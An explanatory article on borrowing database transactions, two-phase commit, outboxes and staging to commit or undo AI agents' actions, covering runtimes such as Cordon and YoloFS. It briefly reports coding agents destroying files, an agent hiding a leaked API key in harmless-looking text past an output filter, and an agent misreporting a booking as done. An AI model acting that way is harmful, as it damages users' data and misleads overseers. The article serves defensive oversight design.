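# Transactions, two-phase commit and sagas as models for committing or undoing AI agents' actions

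## What a database transaction guarantees and how agent actions differ

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task, such as fixing a bug, cleaning up customer records or booking a trip. Many such tasks fail partway, after some actions have already changed files, databases or other people's systems. Database engineers met a similar problem when banks and airlines moved their records onto shared computers. They responded by developing the transaction, a group of actions that a system guarantees will either all take effect or all leave no trace. Two related designs, two-phase commit and the saga, deal with work spread over several systems or over a long time. In 2026 several research groups built agent runtimes (the software that runs an agent and carries out its actions) on these ideas. The ideas fit agents imperfectly,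 mainly because an agent, unlike a database, usually doesn't control all the data it would have to restore.

The language model only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness in *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), sends the model its instructions and the history so far, reads the reply, performs any action it requests and adds the result to the history for the next round. Each request to another program or service is a tool call. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and outside programs. The *Tools* section of the MCP specification (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model, rather than a fixed script, decides which tool to call and when.

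An effect is a lasting or outwardly visible change that a tool call causes. Deleting a file has an effect, while reading one does not. Some effects stay on the agent's own machine. Others change an external service, a system that someone else runs and that the agent's operator can call but not alter or restore. As Guo and colleagues point out, the provider owns the service's state, and the agent can see and change it only through the operations the service offers. For example, an agent can't cancel a flight booking if the airline's booking system offers no way to cancel.

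### The four properties

Jim Gray, who did much of the founding work on transactions at IBM in the 1970s, traced the idea to contract law, where the parties negotiate and then a signature or handshake binds them all at once. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) listed atomicity, consistency and durability as the three properties of a transaction. His 1998 Turing Award citation, reproduced in *Jim Gray at IBM* (Lindsay, 2008), adds isolation, and the four properties are known by the acronym ACID.

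A transfer of $100 from Alice's bank account to Bob's needs two updates, a debit and a credit. Atomicity means that both updates take effect or neither does; without it, a crash between the two could take $100 from Alice and give Bob nothing. Consistency means that if the data obeys the system's rules before the transaction, it still does afterwards; without it, a transfer could push Alice's balance below zero at a bank that forbids overdrafts. Isolation means that transactions running at the same time do not see each other's unfinished changes. Without it, in an example from the manual for the PostgreSQL database, a program totalling the branch balances could count the debit from Alice's branch but miss the credit to Bob's. Durability means that a finished change survives later failures; without it, the bank could confirm the transfer and then lose it in a power cut.

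A transaction's changes become final at the commit. Until then the system can perform a rollback, which undoes them. In PostgreSQL, a programmer writes BEGIN before a group of updates and COMMIT after it, or ROLLBACK to cancel everything since BEGIN.

Isolation also protects the ability to undo a transaction. Suppose a second transaction reads Bob's new balance, acts on it and commits, and the transfer then aborts. The database would have to undo a transaction that has already committed, which would violate durability. Gray explains that the system can prevent this only by hiding a transaction's changes from others until it commits, most simply by locking each record on first access.

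### Recovering from a crash with a log

Atomicity and durability rest on a log, a file in which the database records each change before it alters the data proper. In the scheme that Lindsay describes, write-ahead logging, every log record holds the old and the new value, and the record reaches permanent storage before the changed data do. If Alice has $500 and Bob $200, the log of the transfer runs:

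1. Transfer begins.
2. Alice: old value $500, new value $400.
3. Bob: old value $200, new value $300.
4. Transfer commits.

If the power fails after line 2, Alice's stored balance may be $400 or still $500, depending on what had reached the disk. On restart, the database finds no commit record for the transfer, so it undoes the change by writing back the old value, $500. If the power fails after line 4, the transfer has committed, even if neither new balance has reached the data files. The database then redoes the transfer by writing the new values, $400 and $300, from the log. Whether it undoes or redoes the transfer depends on a single log write, the commit record, so the transfer is never half final.

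The system can crash again during recovery, so Gray requires that undo and redo be restartable. The system compares the version number on the data with the one the step should produce, and does nothing if the step has already happened.

Crashes are only one reason to abort a transaction. Gray observed that even a system that never broke down would have to cancel some transactions because of typing errors, insufficient funds, timeouts or an operator's change of mind. He estimated that data-entry and authorization errors cause one transaction in a hundred or more to fail. These failures are a closer parallel for agents than crashes are, because agents often abandon a task when the model selected a bad action or a step proved impossible, even though every machine is working.

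### Unprotected, protected and real actions

A log helps undo a change only if the system can restore the earlier value. Gray compared the log to the thread that Theseus followed back out of the labyrinth, which let him retrace his steps but did not bring the Minotaur back to life. Gray therefore sorted actions into three kinds.

- An unprotected action needs no undoing or redoing. Writing to a temporary file is his example.
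- A protected action is one that the system can and must undo if the transaction aborts, or redo if the data need rebuilding. Ordinary database updates belong here.
- A real action cannot be undone once done. Gray's examples include operating a cash dispenser or the wing of an aeroplane.

Real actions need separate treatment because an aborted transaction must leave no effect visible to anyone else. The system can use the undo log to reverse a protected action, but it cannot reverse a real one, so it has to delay the real action until the transaction has committed. Once a real action has happened, only a further action can compensate for it, and the compensation may be inadequate. Lindsay suggests that if the system has fired a missile, the compensation could be "debit quantity on hand and send apologies".

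Some common agent actions are easy to classify. Writing working notes to a scratch file is an unprotected action, and sending an email is a real one. Updating a database row is protected, provided the update is inside an open transaction that the operator's system can still roll back.

A payment is harder to classify. Inside the bank it is a protected action with a log behind it. But by the time the agent receives the confirmation, the bank has committed the payment, and the agent has no access to the bank's log. A refund is a new payment in the other direction, perhaps less a fee. Gray proposed a further kind of action for such cases, the nested transaction, which commits by itself, is visible to outsiders at once, and can be reversed only by running a compensating transaction. Most of what an agent does to external services looks like this or like a real action. Even the database row update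 belongs in this group if the tool commits it before returning. The classification therefore depends at least as much on who controls the log as on what the action does.

### A tool call as a transaction of one step

PostgreSQL runs each statement as its own transaction, with an implicit BEGIN and COMMIT, unless the programmer writes BEGIN. An ordinary tool call works in much the same way, except that the agent usually can't group several calls into one transaction. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical runtime that checks or approves a request, executes it directly against the underlying system and loads the result into the agent's memory, treating every request as an independent operation. According to *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), common orchestrators, the programs that sequence an agent's steps, treat a tool's effect as final when the tool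 returns. A task of ten calls is therefore ten transactions, and if the agent gives up after the sixth, the effects of the first six remain.

MCP lets a tool's author describe its behaviour with four yes-or-no labels. According to the protocol's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), the labels indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless and whether it reaches outside systems. All four are hints that nobody enforces, and a server can apply them falsely. None of them indicates whether an action can be reversed. The blog advises authors to mark additive operations as non-destructive, so a tool that sends email could accurately carry that label, because it adds a message and deletes nothing.

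Until recently, researchers paid little attention to rollback in agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory and state in agents, reports that only 27 of the 435 works it coded expose any rollback mechanism.

Gray described the problem in 1981 using the example of a human travel agent who arranges flights, cars and hotel rooms for a customer. The customer thinks of the trip as one transaction, but each airline and hotel treats its booking as a separate transaction, which the agent cannot cancel unilaterally after it completes. Gray wrote that the transaction concept, as he had described it, "crumbles under this example". Arranging a trip can also take far longer than the bank and airline transactions of his day, which lasted a second or two, and a system that holds locks for days while a customer decides will stall everyone else.

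The same trip is a convenient test case when a program replaces the human agent. Mohammadi and colleagues use a version of it, and the invented example below adds prices.

| Step | Price | What the agent can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Book flight | $420 | Cancel within 24 hours for a full refund |
| Book hotel | $300 | Cancel for a $45 fee |
| Book car | $150 | Cancel free of charge |
| Send confirmation email | none | Nothing: no one can recall it |

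Suppose the agent books the flight and the hotel and then finds that no car is available. The $720 of bookings remain in place, and no single log covers them both. If the agent cancels both within the 24 hours, the traveller gets back $675 and loses $45. That loss is the residue, meaning whatever is left of an abandoned task after all the undoing. If the agent had sent the email before trying to book the car, the residue would also include a message announcing a trip that will not take place.

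Each company has probably kept all four properties within its own database, but the trip as a whole lacks them. Atomicity fails as just described. Consistency fails because no company enforces rules that span the bookings, such as matching the hotel nights to the flight dates. Isolation fails because other travellers could see the hotel room as taken while the agent was still looking for a car. One of them may have booked elsewhere, and cancelling the room would not reverse that.

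### Restoring the agent and restoring the world

Many agent products offer a function called checkpoint, rewind or rollback, but it can restore less than its name may suggest. Guo and colleagues compare several of these functions. Some frameworks save the conversation and the workflow's progress, but rewinding these does not undo a database update. Sandboxes, isolated environments in which an agent's commands run, can also save and restore files and running processes, but they cannot undo changes outside the machine. If an agent cleans a remote database and writes a local report of its changes, a restore returns the report to its earlier version but leaves the database changed, so the two disagree.

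Undo can be incomplete even on the local machine. The rewind command in Claude Code, a coding agent, can restore the conversation, the files or both. But according to Anthropic's documentation, it tracks only the edits the agent makes with its file-editing tools. It does not restore files the agent changed by running shell commands, nor most edits by subagents, the helper agents that do parts of the main agent's work. Anthropic advises users to keep using version control for permanent history.

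Restoring only the agent's memory can do harm. If the trip agent crashes after booking the hotel and the operator restores a checkpoint from just before that step, the booking is missing from the agent's history but still in the hotel's database. The agent then books a second room for another $300. *Always-On Agents* lists such duplicate side effects among the characteristic failures of external commitments. The opposite mismatch arises when the operator restores the files but keeps the conversation, because the history then describes changes that no longer exist. Guo and colleagues warn that this can mislead the agent, but that deleting the history would remove the evidence of what had already failed.

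### Three designs for the whole task

One response is to define the entire task as the transaction. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) formally defines a transaction as a finite sequence of steps, each consisting of the model's context, an action and the feedback. If a transaction fails, its intermediate effects are "rolled back or compensated for". Compensation is a weaker guarantee than rollback. Rollback would leave the traveller with $870 and no trip, whereas compensation leaves $825 and, if the email has gone out, a misinformed reader. Chen and colleagues are more explicit about this limit and claim ACID-like rollback only for local state that their runtime can recover.

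Database research offers three ways to organise such a task. In a transaction with staged effects, the runtime prepares changes without making them visible, queues outgoing actions such as the email, and releases everything when it commits. In two-phase commit, a coordinator asks the airline, the hotel and the car firm whether each can complete its booking, and tells them to commit only if all agree. In a saga, each booking commits immediately, and if a later step fails, the runtime runs a compensating action, such as a cancellation, for every booking already made. The agent's own runtime can hold back an email without outside help, but a saga depends on the companies' cancellation terms, and two-phase commit works only if the companies are willing to use a shared protocol.

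## Staging a task's changes until one commit decision

A runtime comes closest to a database transaction when it hides all of a task's changes until the task is finished. Changes to files and databases go to a private copy, where the agent can read its own work. Outgoing actions such as emails wait in an outbox, which is a durable queue. A single commit decision then either makes the copy's changes live and releases the queued actions, or discards both. Until that decision, each change is a staged effect, which the runtime has recorded or prepared but not released.

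Suppose an agent merges duplicate customer records and emails every customer affected. If it makes these changes directly on the live systems and the operator discovers a bad matching rule after 200 merges, the operator has to repair 200 records and can't unsend the 200 emails. With staging, the agent merges the records in a copy and holds the emails in a queue, so the operator can delete both before any customer is emailed.

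### Copies of files

Private copies are an old technique. Gray, McJones and colleagues based the checkpoints of System R, an experimental IBM database, on differential files called shadows (*The Recovery Manager of a Data Management System*). Copying a whole project for every task would be wasteful, so several agent runtimes use copy-on-write, which duplicates a file only when the agent first writes to it and shares the rest with the original. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), a sandbox for agents that explore several alternatives at once, works this way. Coding agents more often use Git worktrees, which duplicate the whole working tree and suit text better than large binary files. *Sandlock* (2026) captures an agent's writes in a separate layer, which the operator can commit, discard or keep once the sandbox exits.

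In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 40% of the cases whose outcome they could establish, the damage was wholly or partly unrecoverable. People are more likely to post about a disaster than a near miss, so this is not a failure rate for agents in general.

YoloFS is a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the disk. When the agent opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS only marks the path as absent, and when the agent renames one, YoloFS changes a pointer. OverlayFS, a layering system built into Linux that other runtimes use for staging, copies the whole file on a rename. YoloFS records every change in a journal and takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can undo one command without losing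 the rest of the session. If the user aborts, YoloFS empties the store, and the original files are unchanged.

Staging cannot undo a read. Once an agent has read a private key, the key is in the model's context, and discarding the staged files does not remove it. YoloFS therefore asks the user before the agent opens sensitive places such as the home directory.

### Database branches and saved agent states

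*BranchBench* (2026) defines a database branch as a named, isolated state that is derived from a parent state, can change independently of it, and shares as much unchanged data with it as possible. In *Git4Data*, Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added such branches to SQL, with commands to compare two branches and merge them under explicit rules for conflicts. The agent works on a branch, and the operator merges or deletes it. Branches are already in commercial use. The data platform Bauplan has run millions of jobs across hundreds of thousands of them, according to *GitLake* (2026).

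*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents on Neon, a hosted database service, created 20 times more branches and performed 50 times more rollbacks than humans. Current systems can struggle with such heavy branching. In a 1,000-step search described in *Agentic Data Environments* (2026), Neon completed 3% of the steps because it limits concurrent branches, and another database, DoltgreSQL, completed 17% in two hours because reads slowed as branches multiplied. These results weaken the case for branching as a search method much more than the case for staging, because the search needed hundreds of alternative states, while staging a single task needs one branch.

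A branch covers only its own database. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes an agent runtime that keeps its records in a database, and acknowledges that file changes, shell commands, messages to people and MCP calls cannot take part in the runtime's database transactions.

*AgentGit* (Li, Ping and colleagues, 2025) applies commit, revert and branch to the agent itself. It saves the conversation, tool-call record, environment variables and intermediate reasoning, and the agent can return to any saved point or branch from it. This mainly saves repeated work. If a workflow has n steps and step i offers xᵢ options, trying every combination from the beginning takes n·x₁·x₂···xₙ steps, while branching takes x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂···xₙ. For a four-step workflow with one option at the first step and two at each of the others, branching reduces the total from 32 steps to 15.

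In the team's experiment, agents retrieved abstracts of papers and wrote about them using different prompts. AgentGit was the fastest of four frameworks and used far fewer tokens than two of them, but about as many as LangGraph, the framework it extends. None of the steps changed an outside system, so the experiment did not test whether AgentGit can undo such changes. The project's repository page, *Agent Git* (2025), lists "tool reversal" for database writes and API calls among its features. Reversing a call that an outside service has already committed would require compensation.

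| Method | What it can restore | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Git | Tracked files in the repository | Ignored files and files elsewhere; the agent can also delete the history |
| ZFS or Btrfs snapshot | A chosen directory tree or the whole file system | The line between the agent's changes and other people's, so a restore may discard both |
| OverlayFS layer | The files as they were before the session | The states between one command and the next |
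| YoloFS | Files the agent changed, command by command | Secrets already read and messages already sent |
| Database branch | The tables in that database | Files, other databases and outside services |
| AgentGit checkpoint | The agent's history and variables | Changes its tool calls made elsewhere |

### From Gray's rule to the outbox

None of these copies helps with an email, so Gray required a system to delay real actions until after the commit. Gray also wanted the device performing each action to record that it was done and ignore any command to repeat it. Business software still applies both requirements when it sends messages.

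*Exactly-once intuition*, a guide to message processing, uses the term "ghost message" for a message about a change that never happened, like the email announcing a trip that the agent then failed to book. The way to avoid them is to prepare the changes, commit them, and only then publish the messages.

The transactional outbox prevents a crash between committing and publishing from losing the message. When a customer places an order, the shop's program writes the order and a second record, "send a confirmation to Alice", in the same database transaction. A separate process later reads the second record, sends the email and marks the record as sent. If the program crashes before the commit, neither record exists. If it crashes after the commit, the process finds the unsent record on restart and sends the email. But if the process crashes after sending the email and before marking the record,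 it will send the email again. Particular Software, which sells a messaging framework with an outbox, therefore warns that receivers must tolerate duplicates.

The outbox guarantees that the instruction to send exists if and only if the order does. Delivery can still fail, for example if Alice's address is wrong. The guarantee depends on keeping the order and the instruction in one database, so that a single commit covers both. An agent that edits files, updates a database and queues messages has no such commit unless its runtime supplies one.

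### How Cordon decides on a whole task

Chen and colleagues built such a runtime, Cordon, which intercepts each tool call after the model has chosen the arguments but before the call has any effect. Their main example is an agent that investigates an outage. The agent reads application logs that contain an API key, summarises the failures, writes a note on how to fix them, and prepares a Slack message to the engineers on call.

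In the prepare phase, Cordon applies the note to a shadow copy of the workspace and puts the Slack message in the outbox. It also builds a graph showing which results came from which, in this case from the logs to the summary to the message. In the validate phase, it checks the graph, the staged changes, the queued actions and the agent's permissions together. In the last phase, it either commits, promoting the files and releasing the approved messages, or aborts, discarding the files and blocking the queue. Either way, it keeps a record for audit.

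Chen and colleagues state the commit condition as a formula:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

T is the transaction, E is the set of outgoing actions, and W and D are the local writes and deletions. Cₜ is the set of constraints at the time of the decision, namely what the user currently wants, what the agent is allowed to do and what the system's policy permits. The transaction may commit only if it satisfies these constraints, every outgoing action is still waiting in the outbox, and the runtime can still restore the local state.

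The argument for checking the whole task is that a checker cannot distinguish two histories that look the same to it. A filter on outgoing messages receives only the text of the Slack message. If the agent has encoded the API key or worked it into a summary, the text can look like harmless technical detail, and the filter cannot detect the leak. A check on the earlier call finds only an agent reading logs, which is its job. Cordon can trace the path from the logs to the message and check whether the agent may send material derived from a secret to that channel. A cleanup command may also stay inside the agent's permitted folder and still delete far too much, which becomes obvious once the deletions are in one staged list.

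*Aegis OS* (2026), a runtime for several coding agents working on the same project, offers a simpler check on combined changes. If one agent renames a function while another adds a call to the old name elsewhere in the file, a text merge accepts both edits because they don't overlap. Aegis OS can run the compiler on the merged copy, and if compilation fails, it aborts the commit before touching any real file.

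Cordon traces where information came from, so it can count a summary as secret-derived even when the summary no longer contains the secret. A strict policy could therefore hold back harmless messages. This did not noticeably hurt ordinary work in the team's tests. On subsets of two standard benchmarks, the agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on τ-bench, and 100% both ways on Terminal-Bench. The check also depends on tools declaring what they read and change. Cordon rejects a tool that can't declare this, or records its call as a breach of the boundary.

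A crash during the commit needs care because the files and the outbox are separate. Before committing, Cordon writes a manifest listing the staged files, deletions and pending actions. If it then crashes, it compares the manifest with what is on disk and either finishes promoting the files or rolls them back. If the crash interrupted a command, Cordon leaves the case to a person because it can't prove how far the command got. It resends a message that may already have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

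### What Cordon's tests measured

Chen and colleagues wrote 45 risky workflows, one for each combination of nine types of existing defence and five types of risk. The risks include mass deletions, routine commands that hide writes to sensitive files, and uploads of material derived from a secret. An unprotected agent committed the harmful effect in all 45. The team's adapted versions of the existing defences stopped 14 before commit, missed 26 and detected 5 only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit.

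The score is less impressive than it looks because Cordon's designers also designed the test. They chose risks that show up across a whole task, which is where Cordon checks for them. They also wrote the stand-ins for the competing defences, and each type of defence faced only five cases, so the figure of 14 does not indicate what several defences would stop together. The result is good evidence that the mechanism works on the patterns its designers had in mind. It is much harder to guess how it would do against a failure they had not thought of or an attacker who knew its rules.

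Waiting for approval slowed the agent, but staging did not. When every risky action was approved, the mean task time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait. Excluding the wait, tasks took 24.6 to 27.9% less time with Cordon than without it. When every risky action was rejected, the mean fell to 23.6 seconds, including the wait, because rejections cut tasks short.

The rollback test used scripted failures and no model. Over 15 trials, Cordon's median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds and left no differences in the files, and the agent's next step worked every time. Git's restore command took 10.99 milliseconds and left a median of 73 differences, mostly because it doesn't restore untracked files, and the next step failed in all 15 trials. A more thorough Git reset that also deletes untracked files passed 12 of 15 trials, failing where the agent had changed file permissions.

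The 4.17 milliseconds cover only the rollback. The total time, including the failed step and the check afterwards, was 179 milliseconds for Cordon and 100 to 111 for the Git methods, because Cordon does much of its bookkeeping before anything goes wrong. The difference hardly matters in a 25-second task, and leaving no debris seems well worth the extra time. These trials concern local files and don't apply to messages already released.

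### ACID-Agent's retry cycles

*Agentic Transaction* introduces ACID-Agent, a data-analysis system that uses staging for a different purpose, to stop an agent from building on its own mistakes. The paper redefines each of the four ACID properties and adds "semantic" to its name.

| Property | In a database | In ACID-Agent's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | All changes take effect or none do | Effects become visible only after the required operations and checks succeed; otherwise the system rolls back or compensates for what it can |
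| Consistency | The data still obey the rules | The result fits the task, the constraints and the evidence, even if the steps differ between runs |
| Isolation | Transactions do not see each other's unfinished changes | Agents do not interfere with each other in ways that a declared policy forbids, but may share information |
| Durability | Committed changes survive failures | Committed work, its evidence and its recovery data outlast the model's context |

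ACID-Agent divides a task into cycles. In each cycle, it explores the data with read-only code, writes and runs the code for the next step, and validates the outcome. If validation succeeds, it adds the new files to the workspace and the step to its memory. If not, it discards the files, keeps the failed attempt out of its memory, and retries with the feedback up to twice.

Validation checks for execution errors, has a language model review the work, and measures whether the code uses the agent's findings. For the last check, ACID-Agent uses a small local model to compute the probability of the code with and without the evidence, and it retries if the difference is too small. For example, if the agent has found that a sensor records missing readings as −999, code that drops those values becomes much more probable when the model is given that finding, but code that ignores it does not. This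 measure is only a proxy, and code that draws a wrong conclusion from the evidence could still pass.

The designers report a 10.6% improvement over Claude Code, measured in percentage points. On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, Claude Code scored 64.0 and their system scored 74.6 when both used the model Qwen3.5. With a stronger model, GLM-5.2, the gain was only 3.2 points, from 74.2 to 77.4, and the cost rose from $0.12 to $0.61. The benefit may shrink as models improve, but two models are too few to be sure.

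In a smaller experiment that bears more directly on rollback, failed attempts stayed in the workspace and memory, and the score in one of the benchmark's six domains fell from 90.0 to 78.3. Discarding failed work evidently helped the agent reason better about the rest of the task. But the benchmark measures answer quality, and none of its tasks required the agent to cancel a booking or hold back an email.

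### Whether "atomic" still means the same thing

Cordon meets Gray's all-or-nothing standard for the local state it controls. For the actions queued in its outbox, only the decision to release them is all-or-nothing. If Cordon releases three actions, for example, the second may fail after the first has gone out. Two-phase commit tries to prevent this by asking every service beforehand whether it can commit.

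ACID-Agent departs further from Gray. It commits each cycle separately, so a task abandoned in the eighth cycle can leave the first seven cycles' work committed. Its definition also allows compensation instead of rollback, which Gray's does not. Whether a step commits depends partly on a model's estimate of its quality, while a database applies fixed rules that always give the same result.

Even a purely local commit may not take effect all at once. YoloFS applies staged changes path by path, and committing more than 100,000 files took 3.5 seconds in one test. Another program reading the folder during that time could presumably find a mixture of old and new files, which a database would hide. This is harmless for most coding projects but might not be for a live website's configuration.

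### When the agent needs a result that does not exist yet

Staging local changes barely hinders the agent, since it can read its own copy. If it edits a program and runs the tests, the tests use the edited version. Cordon also lets read-only calls through, so an agent can look up prices and availability as usual. But when an action is queued, no outside service has processed it yet, so the runtime has no real result to return and can only reply with something like "queued".

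Delaying the result hardly matters for an email, because a successful send returns little more than an acknowledgement. A flight booking returns a reference number, a final price and perhaps a changed departure time, which the trip-planning agent needs to choose the hotel nights and write the confirmation. If the agent waits for these details, it may wait forever, because the runtime won't release the booking until the task is finished. If it assumes the booking will succeed and the airline then has no seats left, the queued hotel booking and email are both wrong. The operator could commit the flight separately to get a real result, but the traveller would be left with a $420 flight if the hotel or car booking then failed, which staging was supposed to prevent.

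Placeholders solve part of the problem. The agent can write the email with a blank for the reference number, and the runtime can fill it in once the airline replies. This works when a later step only copies the value, but not when the agent needs it to decide something, such as whether a late arrival calls for a hotel near the airport. If the runtime replied "success" to keep the agent moving, that would be worse than replying "queued", because the agent might then tell the user that the trip is booked.

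Chen and colleagues do not say how Cordon replies to a queued action, so it is hard to judge from their tests how often staging would stall a task. Mohammadi and colleagues settle effects according to their type, with a gate for irreversible ones. As a rule of thumb, the outbox works well for actions at the end of a task, such as notifications and reports, but is poorly suited to actions in the middle.

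### Approving a finished set of changes

The commit point is also a good time to involve a person. Most coding agents ask for permission before individual commands, which interrupts the work and gives the user little information. A prompt for "python3 setup.py", for example, does not show what the script will do to the files. Zhong and colleagues found that user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports, and in 80 of those the user had switched to automatic approval. That is understandable, since a single session can produce hundreds of prompts.

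Staging lets the agent work without interruption, and the person then reviews what it changed. *StagedWorkspace* (2026), a runtime for office work, shows proposed changes by line in text, by cell in spreadsheets and by slide in presentations. The person can also read a queued email before it goes out. Cordon ties each approval to one action, one destination and a limited time, so approving one Slack message does not authorise the next.

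Zhong and colleagues tested what happens when a routine command secretly does damage. They prepared 11 small projects, including one in which a code checker also deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in 10 projects and asked the user before going ahead in the other. With YoloFS, which listed the changed files after each command, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of the 11. In the other three, it treated the damage as normal. For example, one deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, and the agent noted the deletion but treated it as part of deployment. The change was still staged, so the user could reject it. This is a strong reason for YoloFS's rule that an agent can't commit its own changes. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, though, and an agent would probably miss more damage in a large project.

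On 112 routine file operations, YoloFS needed 0.4 user decisions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. Codex, which runs commands in a sandbox first, also needed 0.4. A script that allowed every request stood in for the user, so the test counted interruptions but did not measure how carefully people would review the final list of changes. Someone who approves a hundred prompts without reading them may well do the same with a list of a thousand changed files. Summaries and automatic checks can shorten the list, but a careful review still takes time, and the files or prices that the approved changes were based on may be out of date when it is finished.

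## Two-phase commit across several services

With an outbox alone, one released action can succeed and the next can fail. In two-phase commit, a process called the coordinator first asks every system involved, called a participant, whether it can finish its part. The coordinator then decides the outcome for all the participants, and they carry it out. For the trip, the participants would be the booking systems of the airline, the hotel and the car firm. If no car is available, the car firm's system votes no and the other two discard their bookings, so the traveller pays no cancellation fee.

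### The steps of the protocol

The participants do the work provisionally before any vote. The airline's system assigns a seat and the hotel's assigns a room, each in its own open transaction, so the agent can already see a real price and departure time. When the agent finishes, the runtime asks the coordinator to commit. X/Open's *Distributed Transaction Processing* (1991), an industry standard better known as XA, sets out the following sequence.

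1. The coordinator sends each participant a prepare request, which asks whether it can guarantee to commit its part.
2. A participant that can do so writes everything it will need to its own durable log.
3. The participant then votes yes. If it can't give the guarantee, it undoes its work and votes no.
4. If every vote is yes, the coordinator writes a commit record and a list of the participants to its log, and only then tells them to commit. If any participant votes no or fails to answer in time, the coordinator tells the others to roll back.
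5. Each participant makes its changes final or discards them, releases its locks and acknowledges. The coordinator can then forget the transaction.

As in a single database, one log record determines the outcome. The coordinator does not need to record a rollback, because after a crash it treats a missing commit record as a decision to roll back.

A yes vote is a much stronger statement than "rooms available" on a website. Under XA, a participant that votes yes guarantees that it can later commit or roll back as instructed, even if it crashes in between. The hotel's system may drop the booking for any reason before it votes, but once it votes yes, it has to keep both options open until the decision arrives.

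With three participants, the protocol takes eight messages by the count in *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004). One participant sends its yes vote without being asked, the coordinator sends prepare requests to the other two, those two vote, and the coordinator sends the decision to all three (1 + 2 + 2 + 3). This count, 3N − 1 for N participants, excludes acknowledgements. If the coordinator has to ask all three participants and all three acknowledge the decision, the total is 12. In both cases, each participant and the coordinator make one durable log write, for a total of four.

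Two-phase commit adds little time when nothing fails. Gray and Lamport's sequence has four message delays, so if each message takes 50 milliseconds, the exchange adds 0.2 seconds plus the time for the log writes.

### When the coordinator crashes after the vote

Suppose all three booking systems have voted yes and the coordinator then crashes. The hotel's log contains a yes vote but no decision, so the hotel's system cannot determine whether the coordinator committed. If the coordinator wrote its commit record before crashing, the airline may already have received the decision and issued the ticket, and releasing the room would leave the traveller with a flight and no hotel. If the coordinator crashed before writing the record, it will roll the transaction back when it restarts, and committing the room would leave the traveller paying for a hotel without a flight. The only safe choice for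 the hotel's system is to wait for the decision.

A waiting participant can sometimes learn the decision from the others. If the airline has received the instruction to commit, the hotel can commit too. But if all three are still waiting, they can't decide the outcome among themselves, because the coordinator may have written its commit record without sending the decision to anyone.

In the meantime, the seat, the room and the car stay locked. If the hotel keeps a single record of how many rooms are left each night, a lock on that record blocks everyone's bookings for that night. Restarting the hotel's database doesn't release the lock. According to Apache's database documentation page *Recovered Global Transactions*, recovery puts a prepared transaction back into the prepared state, where it again awaits instructions.

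XA allows a prepared participant to stop waiting and commit or roll back by itself, which the standard calls a heuristic decision. If the hotel rolls back after six hours and the coordinator then restarts with a commit record in its log, the flight is booked without the room, and the transaction is no longer all-or-nothing. The participant has to record what it did and report it so that someone can notice and repair the mismatch.

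An agent's operator should therefore consider where the coordinator runs. A laptop would be a poor choice, because closing the lid at the wrong moment could block a hotel's bookings until the owner reopened it.

### Three-phase commit and Paxos Commit

Three-phase commit adds a round between the vote and the commit. After a unanimous yes, the coordinator announces that a commit is coming and sends the commit only after every participant has acknowledged the announcement. If the coordinator crashes and a surviving participant has not received the announcement, no one can have committed yet, so the survivors can safely abort. This reasoning depends on messages and replies arriving within a known time. On a network with unpredictable delays, a participant that seems dead may only be slow, and two groups that have lost contact with each other may reach opposite decisions.

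Some earlier attempts to repair two-phase commit appointed a replacement coordinator. Gray and Lamport knew of none that had a complete algorithm and a proof that it met a clearly stated condition. They noted that a standard textbook did not explain what a participant should do if two processes both claimed to be the coordinator.

In their own design, Paxos Commit, the outcome no longer depends on one machine's log. Each participant sends its vote to a group of processes called acceptors, which record it. Lamport's earlier consensus algorithm, Paxos, ensures that the group never settles on two different versions of the same vote. If the process leading the exchange crashes, another can take over, recover the recorded votes from a majority of acceptors and finish. If a vote is missing, the new leader can have the acceptors record "aborted" in its place.

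Paxos Commit needs 2F + 1 acceptors to survive F failures, and F + 1 of them must be working. Tolerating one failure therefore takes three acceptors. By Gray and Lamport's formulas, committing the trip would then take 12 messages and five durable writes, compared with eight messages and four writes for two-phase commit. With F = 0, Paxos Commit has one acceptor and reduces to ordinary two-phase commit.

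Paxos Commit never lets some participants commit while others abort, however slow the network, as long as processes follow the algorithm and corrupted messages can be detected. It needs a period of reasonably prompt communication to finish, and Gray and Lamport cite a theorem by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson which implies that such a requirement is unavoidable. Without any assumption about timing, no deterministic protocol can both keep participants consistent and guarantee progress if even one process may fail.

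Neither design helps when a service cannot prepare, because every participant still has to vote. A prepared participant that loses contact with all the others still has to wait.

### What each participant has to offer

Two-phase commit works only with systems that provide three things.

- A prepared state that survives a crash. The participant must be able to restart and still either finish the work or undo it.
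- Obedience to an outside coordinator. Once it has voted yes, the participant has to accept a decision made on someone else's computer.
- A way to ask for the outcome. After a failure, the two sides must be able to find out which transactions are still open and how they ended.

XA supplied all of these for databases, file systems and similar software. It gives each transaction an identifier that the coordinator and the participants both record. After a crash, the coordinator gets a list of prepared transactions from each participant and compares it with its own log.

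OASIS's *Web Services Atomic Transaction (WS-AtomicTransaction) Version 1.2* (2009) applied the same idea to web services, so that transaction systems from different vendors could work together. A service could declare, for each operation, whether a caller was allowed or required to include it in a transaction. A participant that had not received a decision could resend its yes vote. The coordinator would then repeat the decision, or reply with a rollback if it had no record of the transaction.

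The standard describes atomic transactions as short and as commonly requiring a high level of trust between participants. A transaction can have an expiry time, but a participant may abort on expiry only if it has not yet decided to prepare. OASIS warns that a permanent loss of contact while a participant is in doubt can corrupt data.

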